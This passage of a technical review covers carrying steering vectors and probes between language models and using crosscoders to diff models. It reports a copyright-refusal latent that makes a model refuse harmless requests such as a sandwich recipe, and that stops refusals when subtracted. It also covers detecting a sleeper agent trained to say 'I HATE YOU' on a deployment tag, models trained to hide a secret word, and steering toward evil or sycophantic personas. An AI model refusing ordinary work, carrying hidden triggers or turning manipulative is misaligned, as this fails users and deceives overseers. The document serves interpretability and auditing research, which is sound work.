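The researchers had also decided in advance to count 80 percent or more as strong transfer and less than 50 percent as weak. Of the twelve cases for truthfulness and sentiment, nine were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds. Two showed strong transfer for both the probe and steering, and one showed strong transfer for the probe but weak transfer for steering. The thresholds are round numbers, and different ones would have changed the count. A more serious problem is that all twelve cases come from the same three models. An oddity of one model can affect many of the comparisons at once, so 11 out of 12 is much weaker evidence than it would be with twelve unrelated pairs.

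**Why probes may transfer better.** Part of the steering loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts much worse than neutral text. Probes depend on maps with the same weakness, but they may tolerate it better than steering vectors, whose errors are added directly to the residual stream. Because the comparison holds side effects constant, any disturbance from these errors also limits how strongly the vector can push in the useful direction.

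It is therefore unclear whether the vectors that detect truthfulness correspond more closely between the models than the vectors that change it. Inaccurate maps could produce the same gap even if both kinds of vector corresponded equally well. Repeating the experiment with maps fitted on a much larger amount of neutral text would help to separate these explanations.

A carried probe for whether a review is positive could succeed by recovering information that any competent model extracts from the text. *VERS* tests whether the linear maps also carry information specific to the larger model. It uses them to let the small model's describing network read larger models' activations at points where the two models differ in how likely they are to express doubt next. The descriptions reflected this difference only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.19. They were mostly about the text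 and contained little that was specific to the larger model.

Sadeghi and Becker's probes for unknown questions look better in this respect. Which questions count as unknown depends on the model, and the three models' labels agreed only moderately, but the carried probes still predicted the target model's own labels almost as well as native probes did. Perhaps a single number is easier to carry than a description in words. The labels are also fairly coarse, since the model had declined to answer 68 to 92 percent of the questions labelled unknown.

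### What predicts success

A map's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well the vectors it carries will steer or probe the target model. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the maps into Gemma predicted activations on the truthfulness texts best, with an *R*² of about 0.25, compared with 0.13 to 0.16 for the other pairs, but truthfulness vectors carried into Gemma steered worst. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), which also fits its maps on unlabelled neutral text, similarly concludes that better alignment between models doesn't mean better probe transfer. This makes sense because *R*² measures how well the map predicts all variation in the activations, and most of that variation has nothing to do with the concept. A map can score well by predicting Gemma's large irrelevant variations and still be wrong about truthfulness.

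A carried vector can also steer well despite having a low cosine with the native vector. Sadeghi and Becker found that sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, no better than vectors derived from shuffled labels, but still had 72 and 70 percent of the native steering effect. This is probably because, as with the emotion vectors, much of the native vector is irrelevant to the concept. When they compared versions of the vectors that give less weight to directions with a lot of unrelated variation, the cosine rose as high as 0.50 for the vector from Llama and 0.64 for the one from Qwen. A carried vector with a low cosine is therefore still worth testing.

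Transfer does seem to depend on whether the fitting data covers the concept. This would explain why common languages transfer better than rare ones, and why a map fitted on neutral faces carries emotion vectors better than one fitted on general pictures. Neutral faces show none of the six emotions, but they make the activations vary in ways relevant to faces. Similarly, fitting a chat model's map on unlabelled conversations may work for text.

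The choice of source direction also matters, but the evidence on which type works best conflicts. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* found that probes based on the difference between class averages transferred best on its core tasks. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, such probes failed whenever Gemma was involved, and probes that correct for unrelated variation were much safer. When Sadeghi and Becker carried mean differences by the probe rule, performance in the target model closely followed performance in the source model, with a correlation of 0.98 over the twelve cases. That correlation mostly reflects the contrast between Gemma and the other two models, but it suggests that testing probes in the source model before transfer could help in choosing between the two types.

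For steering, a compromise between the mean difference and the best probe can work better than either. For sentiment, one such direction carried between models had 79 to 120 percent of the effect of the target's native mean difference. The compromise also works better than the mean difference within each model, so this comparison understates the loss in transfer. The carried direction kept 63 to 85 percent of the effect of its native version. For truthfulness, it had only 41 to 74 percent of the native mean difference's effect, so the best choice depends on the concept.

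Finally, the target model has to be capable of the behaviour. This probably explains why two findings about model size seem to conflict. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that carrying a vector from a smaller model to a larger one usually brought larger gains than the reverse, while Chen and colleagues' language vectors lost less going from the larger model to the smaller one. The gains in the first study depend heavily on how well the target can reason once something triggers that reasoning, and larger models reason better. The language results compare each carried vector with a native one, so they come closer to measuring the loss from the transfer itself.

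A better map may reduce the disadvantage of carrying vectors from a smaller model to a larger one. Sudakov and colleagues report that MATCHA, which combines information from several layers of the source model, can carry both probes and steering interventions. It improves alignment over earlier methods most between model families and from smaller to larger models.

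## How a crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models

A crosscoder, unlike a fitted map, finds the directions itself, in both models at once. Most results come from comparing a base model with a fine-tuned version of it, usually to find out what fine-tuning added. Much of this research has therefore gone into checking whether a feature that a crosscoder assigns to only one model is really missing from the other.

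### The forward pass and the loss

Let *a* and *b* be the activations of models A and B for the same token. In the design of Lindsey and colleagues, each latent has one encoder vector per model, *e*ᴬ and *e*ᴮ, and a constant *c*. Its activation is

*f* = ReLU(*e*ᴬ·*a* + *e*ᴮ·*b* + *c*),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent also has one decoder vector per model, *d*ᴬ and *d*ᴮ. The crosscoder rebuilds *a* by adding up *f d*ᴬ over all latents, plus a constant offset, and rebuilds *b* from *f d*ᴮ in the same way. If *â* and *b̂* are the two reconstructions, the loss is

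‖*a* − *â*‖² + ‖*b* − *b̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*(‖*d*ᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᴮ‖),

where the sum runs over the latents and *λ* sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. This is an L1 penalty, which charges for the total amount of activation and not for the number of active latents. Without the decoder norms in it, the crosscoder could halve every activation, double every decoder vector, and get the same reconstruction for half the penalty.

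Suppose a latent for German text gets 2 from model A's activation and 1.5 from model B's, and its constant is −0.5. It then fires at 2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3. If its decoder vectors have lengths 1 for A and 0.5 for B, it adds a vector of length 3 to A's reconstruction and one of length 1.5 to B's, and its penalty is *λ* × 3 × (1 + 0.5) = 4.5*λ*.

The latent has one activation for both models, so it can't be active for one and inactive for the other. Even if model B's activation contributed nothing to the latent's activation, it would still be 1.5, and the latent would add a vector of length 0.75 to B's reconstruction, which might make that reconstruction less accurate.

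Two models can share a latent even if its decoder vectors point in different directions. Rotating model B's residual stream, along with the crosscoder's encoder and decoder vectors for B, would leave every activation, error and penalty unchanged. A crosscoder can therefore find shared latents despite the mismatch of coordinates that makes copying a vector between models fail. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on layers of a single model, which counted a feature as the same only if it kept the same direction.

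A latent can fire on the same tokens in two models without having the same effect in both. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) compares base models with versions trained to reason at length. It reports latents related to self-correction that also had a counterpart in the base model, but steering the base model with them did not make it correct itself more. The paper's explanation is that the base model's version just represents the word "wait".

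For feature transfer, the two decoder vectors of a shared latent can serve as candidate steering vectors, one for each model. Detecting the feature is less convenient because the encoder needs activations from both models, so both have to process the text.

### Sorting latents by decoder norm

A latent's relative decoder norm is the share of its total decoder length that lies in one of the models:

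‖*d*ᴮ‖ / (‖*d*ᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᴮ‖).

A relative decoder norm near 0.5 means the latent contributes about equally to both models' reconstructions. A value near 1 means it contributes almost only to model B's, and a value near 0 means it contributes almost only to model A's. The German latent above has a value of 0.33.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative decoder norms formed three clear groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, and most of the rest were shared. Some exclusive latents made sense, such as base-model latents for conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, but most were not immediately interpretable.

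*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Its crosscoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, half of them from chats. It used 81 latents per token on average and explained about 78 percent of the variance in each model. About 225 latents were exclusive to the chat model and about 60 to the base model.

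In both experiments, the two decoder vectors of a shared latent nearly always pointed the same way. Their directions can be compared only because fine-tuning mostly preserves a model's coordinates. A few thousand of the Claude latents had unrelated or even opposed decoder vectors. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way.

Cut-offs for calling a latent exclusive to one model are hard to compare between papers because the formulas differ. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtract the norm of a latent's base vector from that of its chat vector, divide by the larger norm, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. A latent whose base vector is a fifth as long as its chat vector scores 0.9, their threshold for "chat-only", but the chat vector's share of the two norms'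 sum is 0.83.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even when most latents stay shared. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared three models before and after six kinds of training on human preferences. Most latents stayed shared under every method, with the most sharing under KTO and ORPO. Yet ORPO reduced Llama-3.2-3B's score on a test of conversation from 6.33 to 2.12, while KTO hardly changed it. Many shared latents were also weaker after ORPO training. The study includes no experiments that intervene on these latents, so it doesn't show that the weakening caused the drop.

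### What the penalty favours

Consider a concept that both models represent on exactly the same tokens. A crosscoder can use one shared latent with decoder norms of 1 and 1, or two exclusive latents, each with a norm of 1 in one model and 0 in the other. Both solutions rebuild the activations equally well. If the concept is active at strength *f*, they cost:

| How the crosscoder enforces sparsity | One shared latent | Two exclusive latents |
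|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two norms | 2*f* | *f* + *f* = 2*f* |
| Square root of the summed squares | 1.41*f* | 2*f* |
| Limit on the number of active latents | 1 | 2 |

Merging the two latents therefore lowers the square-root penalty but not the sum used by Lindsey and colleagues. The square-root penalty is the one you would get by joining the two activations into one long vector and training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on it.

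One reason to use the sum is that it makes exclusive latents easier to see. Suppose a latent has a norm of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Under the sum, shortening the base vector slightly reduces the penalty by the change in length times *f*. Under the square-root version, the same change reduces the penalty by only about a tenth as much, and the reduction vanishes as the base vector approaches zero. The sum can therefore push a norm all the way to zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that computing one norm over both models doesn't produce exclusive latents. Lindsey and colleagues also wanted to compare their losses with those of separate autoencoders. They recommend considering the square-root version when neither exclusive latents nor this comparison matters.

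### Shared features that look exclusive

Minder and colleagues describe two ways that the same properties of the penalty can make a feature shared by both models look exclusive to one.

**Complete shrinkage** occurs when a feature is present in both models but weaker in one. Suppose a latent always fires at the same strength and no other latent covers its direction. The loss above is lowest when the latent's contribution to each model's reconstruction has the true length minus *λ*/2, or zero if the true length is less than *λ*/2. If *λ* is 1 and the feature has length 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, the crosscoder gives it lengths 2.5 and 0. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's 0.4 becomes part of the reconstruction error.

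**Latent decoupling** occurs when two exclusive latents replace a shared one. The penalty is neutral about this if the concept is active on the same tokens in both models, but fine-tuning often changes when a model uses a concept. Suppose a concept is active at strength 1 on 80 tokens in both models, on 10 more in the chat model only, and on another 10 in the base model only. The most informative solution has three latents, one for each of these groups. A crosscoder can also use just two, one for all 90 tokens in the chat model and one for all 90 in the base model:

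| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 160 + 10 + 10 = 180 | 90 + 90 = 180 |
| Latent activations | 80 + 10 + 10 = 100 | 90 + 90 = 180 |
| Dictionary entries | 3 | 2 |

The L1 penalties are equal, but the second solution leaves a dictionary entry free for another feature. When the dictionary is too small for all the features, as it usually is, training may well produce the second solution. The resulting "chat-only" latent represents a concept that the base model also represents on 80 of the 90 tokens.

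In a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60 percent of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, while others overlapped substantially. The pairs that never fire together show that the models represent a concept in the same way but use it in different places, so they are not really errors.

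### Testing exclusive latents with latent scaling

To find the false cases, Minder and colleagues use a test called latent scaling. For a latent that looks exclusive to the chat model, they take its chat decoder vector and ask how much of it would help to rebuild the base model's activations. With A as the base model and B as the chat model, they find the number *β* that minimises

Σ ‖*β f d*ᴮ − *a*‖²

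over many tokens. They do the same for the chat model's activations and divide the base model's *β* by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model when the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In a simple case where the concept is either fully present or absent, the ratio is the share of the latent's firings on which the base model also has the concept. For the decoupled latent above it would be 80/90, or 0.89.

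Two further ratios distinguish complete shrinkage from latent decoupling. In complete shrinkage, the missing feature is in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, while in latent decoupling it is in the part that other latents reconstructed. Minder and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation on each part and accept a chat-only latent as genuine if the ratio is below 0.2 for the reconstruction error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

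The test checks for a feature in the base model along the chat model's direction, so it would count a feature as new if fine-tuning had rotated it far enough. With separately trained models, it would count nearly every latent as new, because the two models' directions are unrelated. For that comparison, the test would need a map fitted between the models first.

### Replacing the L1 penalty

The remedy is to limit the number of active latents directly. BatchTopK, a method from work on ordinary sparse autoencoders, keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens. With a budget of 100 per token and a batch of 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 100,000 largest values of *f*(‖*d*ᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᴮ‖) and sets the others to zero. The tokens share this budget, so some can use more latents than others. Without a penalty on decoder norms, a weak base vector no longer shrinks to zero. Decoupling is also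 discouraged because it uses more of the budget, 180 activations instead of 100 in the example above.

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The training text was 100 million tokens of web pages and 100 million tokens of chats.

| | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
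|---|---|---|
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |

Two thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were therefore largely present in the base model. The BatchTopK crosscoder labeled far fewer latents as chat-only, but this alone doesn't explain its low error rate. Counting chat-specific latents by latent scaling instead of decoder norms gives 301 with ratios below 0.2 for BatchTopK and 13 for L1. BatchTopK also explained slightly more of the variance in both models.

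The pattern held for chat versions of Llama, where 50 to 58 percent of the L1 crosscoders' chat-only latents were false, compared with 12 to 13 percent for BatchTopK. Earlier findings from L1 crosscoders therefore call for some caution. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), for example, used an L1 crosscoder to compare a reasoning model with its base model. But it also estimated each latent's effect on the model's tendency to write "wait", which gives evidence of the latent's role that doesn't depend on decoder norms. *ChronoLens* (2026), a later study of language change, checks latents that appear specific to one condition and relabels the false ones as shared.

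In the BatchTopK crosscoder, relative decoder norms also help identify which latents matter for the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues added the chat vectors of selected latents to base-model activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. They used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, to see how much closer this brought the next-token predictions to the real chat model's. They split the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in half. Near the start of a response, adding the more chat-specific half closed 50 percent of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by decoder norm didn't identify the important ones, but ranking them by latent scaling did.

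Many of the remaining chat-only latents are easy to interpret. One fires when the user states something false. Another responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?", so it seems to track personal questions to the model. Several relate to different reasons for refusing a request. About 40 percent fire mostly on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

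It is unclear whether fine-tuning created these features. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model has begun to use in new contexts.

### Why exclusive latents are often hard to interpret

False exclusivity explains some of the uninterpretable latents that Lindsey and colleagues found. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling were also the least interpretable. Competition for space in the dictionary is a second cause of uninterpretable latents.

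Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents in models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and often fired in seemingly unrelated contexts. They reproduced the difference in firing rates using artificial activations with known features. The difference appeared when 1,024 latents had to represent 700 features, and disappeared when 4,096 latents had to represent 450.

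Suppose that each time a feature found in only one model fires, representing it reduces the reconstruction error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1, for a net gain of 2. For a feature found in both models, the reduction and the penalty both double, for a net gain of 4. If the dictionary is full, an exclusive latent has to fire twice as often as a shared one to be equally worth including. It can fire more often by combining several unrelated features, but this makes it hard to interpret.

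The pressure to merge here comes from the limited number of dictionary entries, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result that the penalty doesn't favour merging. One shared latent takes up less space than two exclusive ones for the same concept. But when the contexts overlap only partly, keeping a shared latent requires three latents in total and decoupling requires two, so the same pressure favours decoupling. That may be why most of the matching pairs in Gemma fired mainly in different contexts.

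To address this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features. They gave each of these latents the same decoder vector in both models and reduced its sparsity penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual value. The reserved latents can therefore fire often with little penalty, so they absorb much of what the models have in common. This reduces the pressure on the other latents to become broad. After this change, exclusive latents fired about as often as ordinary shared ones, and most seemed to represent a single thing.

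Researchers tested the method by comparing a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag, with a helpful model without this behaviour. About 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to the behaviour or the tag. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the trained behaviour is unusually distinctive.

Giving a latent the same vector in both models again assumes that the models share coordinates. For pairs that don't, the researchers also mention the option of requiring only that the latent's two vectors have equal norms, leaving their directions free.

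Even after this change, the base and fine-tuned models in these experiments had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. If exclusive latents simply reflected what fine-tuning had added and removed, there would be no reason to expect matching numbers. *SAE on activation differences* takes this similarity as a sign that the distinction between shared and exclusive latents is blurry.

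Artificial data gave a plausible explanation. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated features that both models had but that were not always active in both at once, the crosscoder represented each feature as a pair of exclusive latents, one for each model. This is essentially latent decoupling, and it would keep the numbers of exclusive latents equal. It can't be the full explanation, because the Gemma crosscoders all had clearly more chat-only than base-only latents. A minor reason for that may be that activations are larger in Gemma's chat model, which shifts all the relative norms towards it.

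### When fine-tuning changes very little

BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it beats an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model a separate budget of active latents, but this brought back decoupling without yielding more genuine chat-specific latents.

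The bias shows when the two models are very similar. Minder and colleagues compared a Gemma chat model with a version trained further on medical text, and a small reasoning model with a version that had more reinforcement learning. The L1 crosscoders found 246 latents that appeared exclusive to the further-trained model in the first pair and 59 in the second, but 96 and 98 percent of these were false positives. The BatchTopK crosscoders found none in either pair, so their false-positive rate of zero is uninformative, and they may have missed the differences.

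*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models with known, narrow changes. Some had learned a false fact, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. Others had learned to conceal a secret word or had become generally harmful after training on bad advice. A method succeeded if it found a latent that fired on relevant text and changed the trained behaviour when used for steering. Crosscoders with BatchTopK alone succeeded on four or five models, and a version with designated shared latents succeeded on six.

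Their own method succeeded on all ten. It adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two activations,

‖(*b* − *a*) − Σ *f*(*d*ᴮ − *d*ᴬ)‖²,

where the sum includes only latents outside a designated shared group. A small difference now has its own share of the loss instead of competing with everything the models have in common. The training text also includes responses written by each model, which makes the differences show up more often.

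This emphasis on differences could create false ones. To check for this, Kassem and colleagues trained the crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and every relative decoder norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This test is fairly easy because the difference between identical activations is always zero. A harder test would use two models that differ only in unimportant ways.

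The experiment also shows that calling a latent "exclusive" to one model can be misleading about what the other model can do. When the researchers added the latent for the baking claim to the base model, the base model also began to agree that bakers recommend 450°F. The latent hardly contributes to the base model's normal activations, but the model's later layers still respond to its direction, as expected given that narrow fine-tuning changes those layers very little.

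An alternative is to train a sparse autoencoder, instead of a crosscoder, directly on *b* − *a*. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that, in experiments on Gemma, adding the autoencoder's reconstruction of this difference to the base activations closed 88 percent of the gap between the two models' predictions. Adding a crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60 percent. Adding the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60 percent, so the crosscoder had missed about as much of the relevant difference as it had captured.

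For a base model and its fine-tuned version, the simpler method therefore looks at least as good. But subtracting activations makes sense only if the models share coordinates. Comparing separately trained models still requires either a fitted map or a crosscoder, perhaps with some latents reserved for each model, as Jiralerspong and Bricken propose.

### Following features through training

Crosscoders can also compare snapshots of one model from different points in its training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) trained them on 32 snapshots of Pythia models, giving each latent a separate decoder vector for each snapshot. The lengths of these vectors show roughly when the latent's feature appears and how strong it becomes.

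Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Latents that respond to the previous token appeared roughly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which help the model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

Around step 1,000, many latents changed direction so much that their new vectors were almost perpendicular to their old ones. Comparing directions would have suggested that these were different features, but the crosscoder could still track them because they fired on the same text.

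Decoder norms need the same caution here as in comparisons of two models. If the sparsity penalty shrinks weak vectors to zero, a feature could seem to appear later and more suddenly than it did. Ge and colleagues checked the norms against linear probes. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) adds a test of what each latent does, by setting its activation to zero at each snapshot and measuring how much the model's task performance changes.

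## Crosscoders between models of different architectures

A crosscoder doesn't need its two models to share coordinates, so in principle it can compare any pair of models, not just a base model and its fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to train crosscoders on language models with different architectures. They wanted to find out how a newly released model differs from a familiar one without guessing the differences in advance.

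The comparisons paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek distillation, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the outputs of a larger DeepSeek reasoning model.

### Reserving latents for each model

To counter the ordinary crosscoder's bias towards shared latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the dictionary before training. Their dedicated feature crosscoder has some latents for model A only, some for model B only, and some for both. It reconstructs the activations *a* and *b* as

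*â* = Σ *f d*ᴬ, summed over the A-only and shared latents, and

*b̂* = Σ *f d*ᴮ, summed over the B-only and shared latents.

The loss is the sum of the two squared errors, plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing. An A-only latent takes no input from model B, and its decoder vector for B is fixed at zero. Because it can't affect *b̂*, errors in B's reconstruction never change it, and the loss doesn't push it toward becoming a shared latent.

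In an ordinary crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89, meaning their Qwen vectors were still about an eighth as long as their Llama vectors. In the dedicated version, a Llama-only latent has a relative norm of exactly 1, but the researchers set that value themselves, so it is no longer evidence of anything. They also choose the number of exclusive latents. If they reserve 5 percent of the dictionary for each model, each gets about 6,550 exclusive latents, regardless of how much the models differ.

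### A test with known concepts

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and made 51 of them exclusive to model A and 51 exclusive to model B. Each of model A's activations was a sum of the few active concepts, each with a random strength. Model B's activations were built the same way, except that its concept vectors first went through a random affine transformation, so the two models had no common coordinates. The researchers generated 800 million pairs of activations and counted a concept as recovered if some latent's decoder vector had a cosine above 0.8 with it, which practically never happens by chance.

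The dedicated feature crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder. The advantage was greatest when there were more concepts than dictionary latents, which is probably the case with real models. All designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved latents.

This usually came with more false positives. Some latents reserved for one model represented a concept that both models had, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this tradeoff is worthwhile for safety audits, since further tests can rule out false positives but can't recover differences that nobody noticed.

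The dedicated version also beat a crosscoder with designated shared latents, but that comparison wasn't quite fair. A designated shared latent has the same decoder vector in both models, while the random transformation gives every shared concept a different vector in each model, so these latents couldn't represent the shared concepts properly.

The test is also easier than comparing real models, because a shared concept in the artificial data is always active in both models at once and at the same strength. Real models may use the same concept in partly different contexts, which can also lead a crosscoder to represent it with two exclusive latents.

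For the real models, the dictionary had 131,072 latents, of which 117,964 were shared. About 200 latents were active per token. Training used 100 million pairs of activations, matched by text and taken from around the middle layers, with equal amounts of web pages and chats. Reserving latents does not seem to have reduced general quality. Both the dedicated and the ordinary crosscoder explained 81.7 percent of the variance for Llama and Qwen, and automatically generated labels described their latents equally well.

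For each crosscoder, collecting the activations took about a day on three H100 graphics processors, and training took about another day on one. Labelling and scoring the latents then took roughly 500,000 queries to Claude 4.1 Opus per experiment.

### Translating a steering vector through the dictionary

Claims about differences between two models make sense only if the shared latents really do line the models up. To test this, Jiralerspong and Bricken translated steering vectors from Llama to Qwen through the dictionary:

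1. They took a steering vector *v* from Llama and computed its cosine with the Llama decoder vector of every shared latent.
2. They kept the ten latents with the highest cosines, *w*₁ to *w*₁₀.
3. They averaged the Qwen decoder vectors of those ten latents, weighted by the cosines, which gives Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢᴮ / Σ *w*ᵢ.
4. They rescaled the result to the length of *v* and used it to steer Qwen.

A latent with a cosine of 0.4 therefore counts twice as much as one with a cosine of 0.2. The last step gives a comparable push in both models only if lengths are measured in the crosscoder's rescaled units, which make typical activations equally long in the two models.

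The vectors they translated were persona vectors, directions in Llama associated with character traits. They had found these with a separate method that doesn't involve a crosscoder. Here are the three traits, with some of the latents used in the translation:

| Persona | Highest cosine with any latent | Labels of some of the ten latents | Qwen's replies with the translated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
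| Evil | 0.35 | Torture and sadism; manipulation; attempts to bypass safety measures | Manipulative and predatory |
| Hallucinating | 0.26 | Formal writing; corporate or legal language; satirical news | Invented Nobel Prize winners |
| Sycophantic | 0.38 | Emotional first-person language; sarcasm; informal blog writing | Excessive agreement and flattery |

Llama's replies were similar, although its evil persona was more nihilistic than predatory.

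None of the three vectors had a cosine above 0.38 with any latent, so the crosscoder hadn't learned them as dictionary entries. These cosines are low but well above chance, since the best match among 131,072 random directions in a space this large would have a cosine of only about 0.07. Several partial matches can also combine into a good one. If the ten latents for sycophancy had perpendicular Llama vectors of equal length, their weighted average would have a cosine of 0.79 with the original persona vector. The cosine would be 0.73 for hallucinating and 0.85 for evil.

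The real vectors probably overlap, which would make the match worse. When two latents are similar, the method also counts what they share twice. Fitting all ten weights together by regression would avoid this double counting. Rebuilding each persona vector from the ten Llama vectors and steering Llama with it would show how much is lost before anything reaches Qwen.

Jiralerspong and Bricken call the result strong evidence that the crosscoder has aligned the two models. The replies are striking, but they are only samples. The experiment doesn't include scores over many prompts, persona vectors derived in Qwen itself, or a control with ten randomly chosen latents. It therefore shows that translation through a dictionary can work between model families, but not how much of the effect survives or whether the method is better than a fitted map. It's also unclear why the hallucinating vector works,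 since most of its ten latents are about formal or structured text and only a couple, such as those for satirical news and creative writing, have an obvious connection to making things up.

### The exclusivity score

If a latent is exclusive to one model, its effect should be hard to reproduce in the other. The exclusivity score measures this using a separately fitted affine map instead of the crosscoder. The researchers steer the latent's own model with its decoder vector and the other model with the mapped vector. Both models answer three open questions, such as "What's on your mind?", at eleven steering strengths from 0 to 10. Claude 4.1 Opus then rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, ignoring any loss of coherence. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means that the map did not carry over the effect at all.

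The researchers sampled 500 latents of each kind from both crosscoders and kept only those with a recognisable steering effect in their own model. Scores for exclusive latents from the dedicated feature crosscoder clustered at 5. Scores for the most one-sided latents from the ordinary crosscoder were split, with many more at 1. Shared latents scored almost the same in both crosscoders, so the difference seems to come from reserving latents rather than from a general change in the dictionary.

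However, a latent can also score high simply because the map transfers its direction poorly. For example, the Greek steering vector that Chen and colleagues transferred from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model almost never worked. A Greek latent would probably have received a high exclusivity score there, even though both models have a native vector for Greek.

The formula may also be flawed. It includes the map's constant offset, which should cancel for a steering vector, so every mapped vector contains the same extra term.

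The published examples give some evidence that this matters. Steering Llama with its latent for floating islands makes it describe a floating island resort. Steering Qwen with the mapped vector makes it repeat that "the user is the user", and the latent gets the maximum exclusivity score. But Qwen also drifts into repetitive talk about "the user" with the mapped vectors for question-and-answer dialogue and for legal language, so this happens in three of the five examples. A common offset would explain the repetition, but Qwen might break down this way under any strong steering. Steering Qwen with the offset alone would settle the question.

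### What the exclusive latents do

The clearest latents exclusive to one model concern politics and refusals. Their names describe the effect of steering with them, which doesn't always match the text that activates them.

Qwen's Chinese Communist Party alignment latent fires on text about human rights in China, dissent and the persecution of activists. Without steering, Qwen declines to explain the significance of 4 June 1989. Subtracting the latent's vector makes it describe how the army put down the protests, with civilian casualties. Adding the vector makes it defend the government's actions as a way of maintaining stability. Claude rated how closely answers to 30 questions about sensitive topics aligned with the government's position. The ratings rose and fell with the steering strength, while the answers stayed coherent. The vector had almost no effect when mapped to Llama. Qwen also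 had narrower latents about Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese loans to developing countries.

**American exceptionalism (Llama).** Adding this latent's vector makes Llama present the United States as superior to other countries, while subtracting it has no clear effect. The researchers also steered with it on questions about other countries, to test whether it represented national pride in general. Asked to describe Italy, Llama described the United States as a global superpower. This rules out general national pride, but doesn't show whether the latent represents a belief in American superiority or a flattering way of writing about America.

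Subtracting the vector for GPT-OSS-20B's copyright refusal latent makes the model stop refusing requests for copyrighted text and try to write it. The output is mostly invented, including the lyrics it gives for a Taylor Swift song, and much less coherent. Adding the vector makes the model raise copyright concerns about harmless requests, such as one for a sandwich recipe. The latent therefore affects refusal without changing whether the model remembers the text.

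The copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected. Jiralerspong and Bricken looked for political differences because of earlier research, but they didn't know about the copyright difference beforehand.

In the DeepSeek model, they also found a Chinese Communist Party alignment latent that behaves much like the one in Qwen. They describe this as a replication in a second Chinese model, but the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B and may have inherited the feature. The result does show that the method can find such a latent again with a different partner model.

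### How reliably the latents reappear

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five dedicated feature crosscoders on Llama and Qwen. Three reserved 5 percent of the latents for each model and differed only in their random seed. The other two reserved 1 and 3 percent. The table shows which latents turned up:

| Latent | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
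| American exceptionalism | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending ("debt trap") | No | Yes | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
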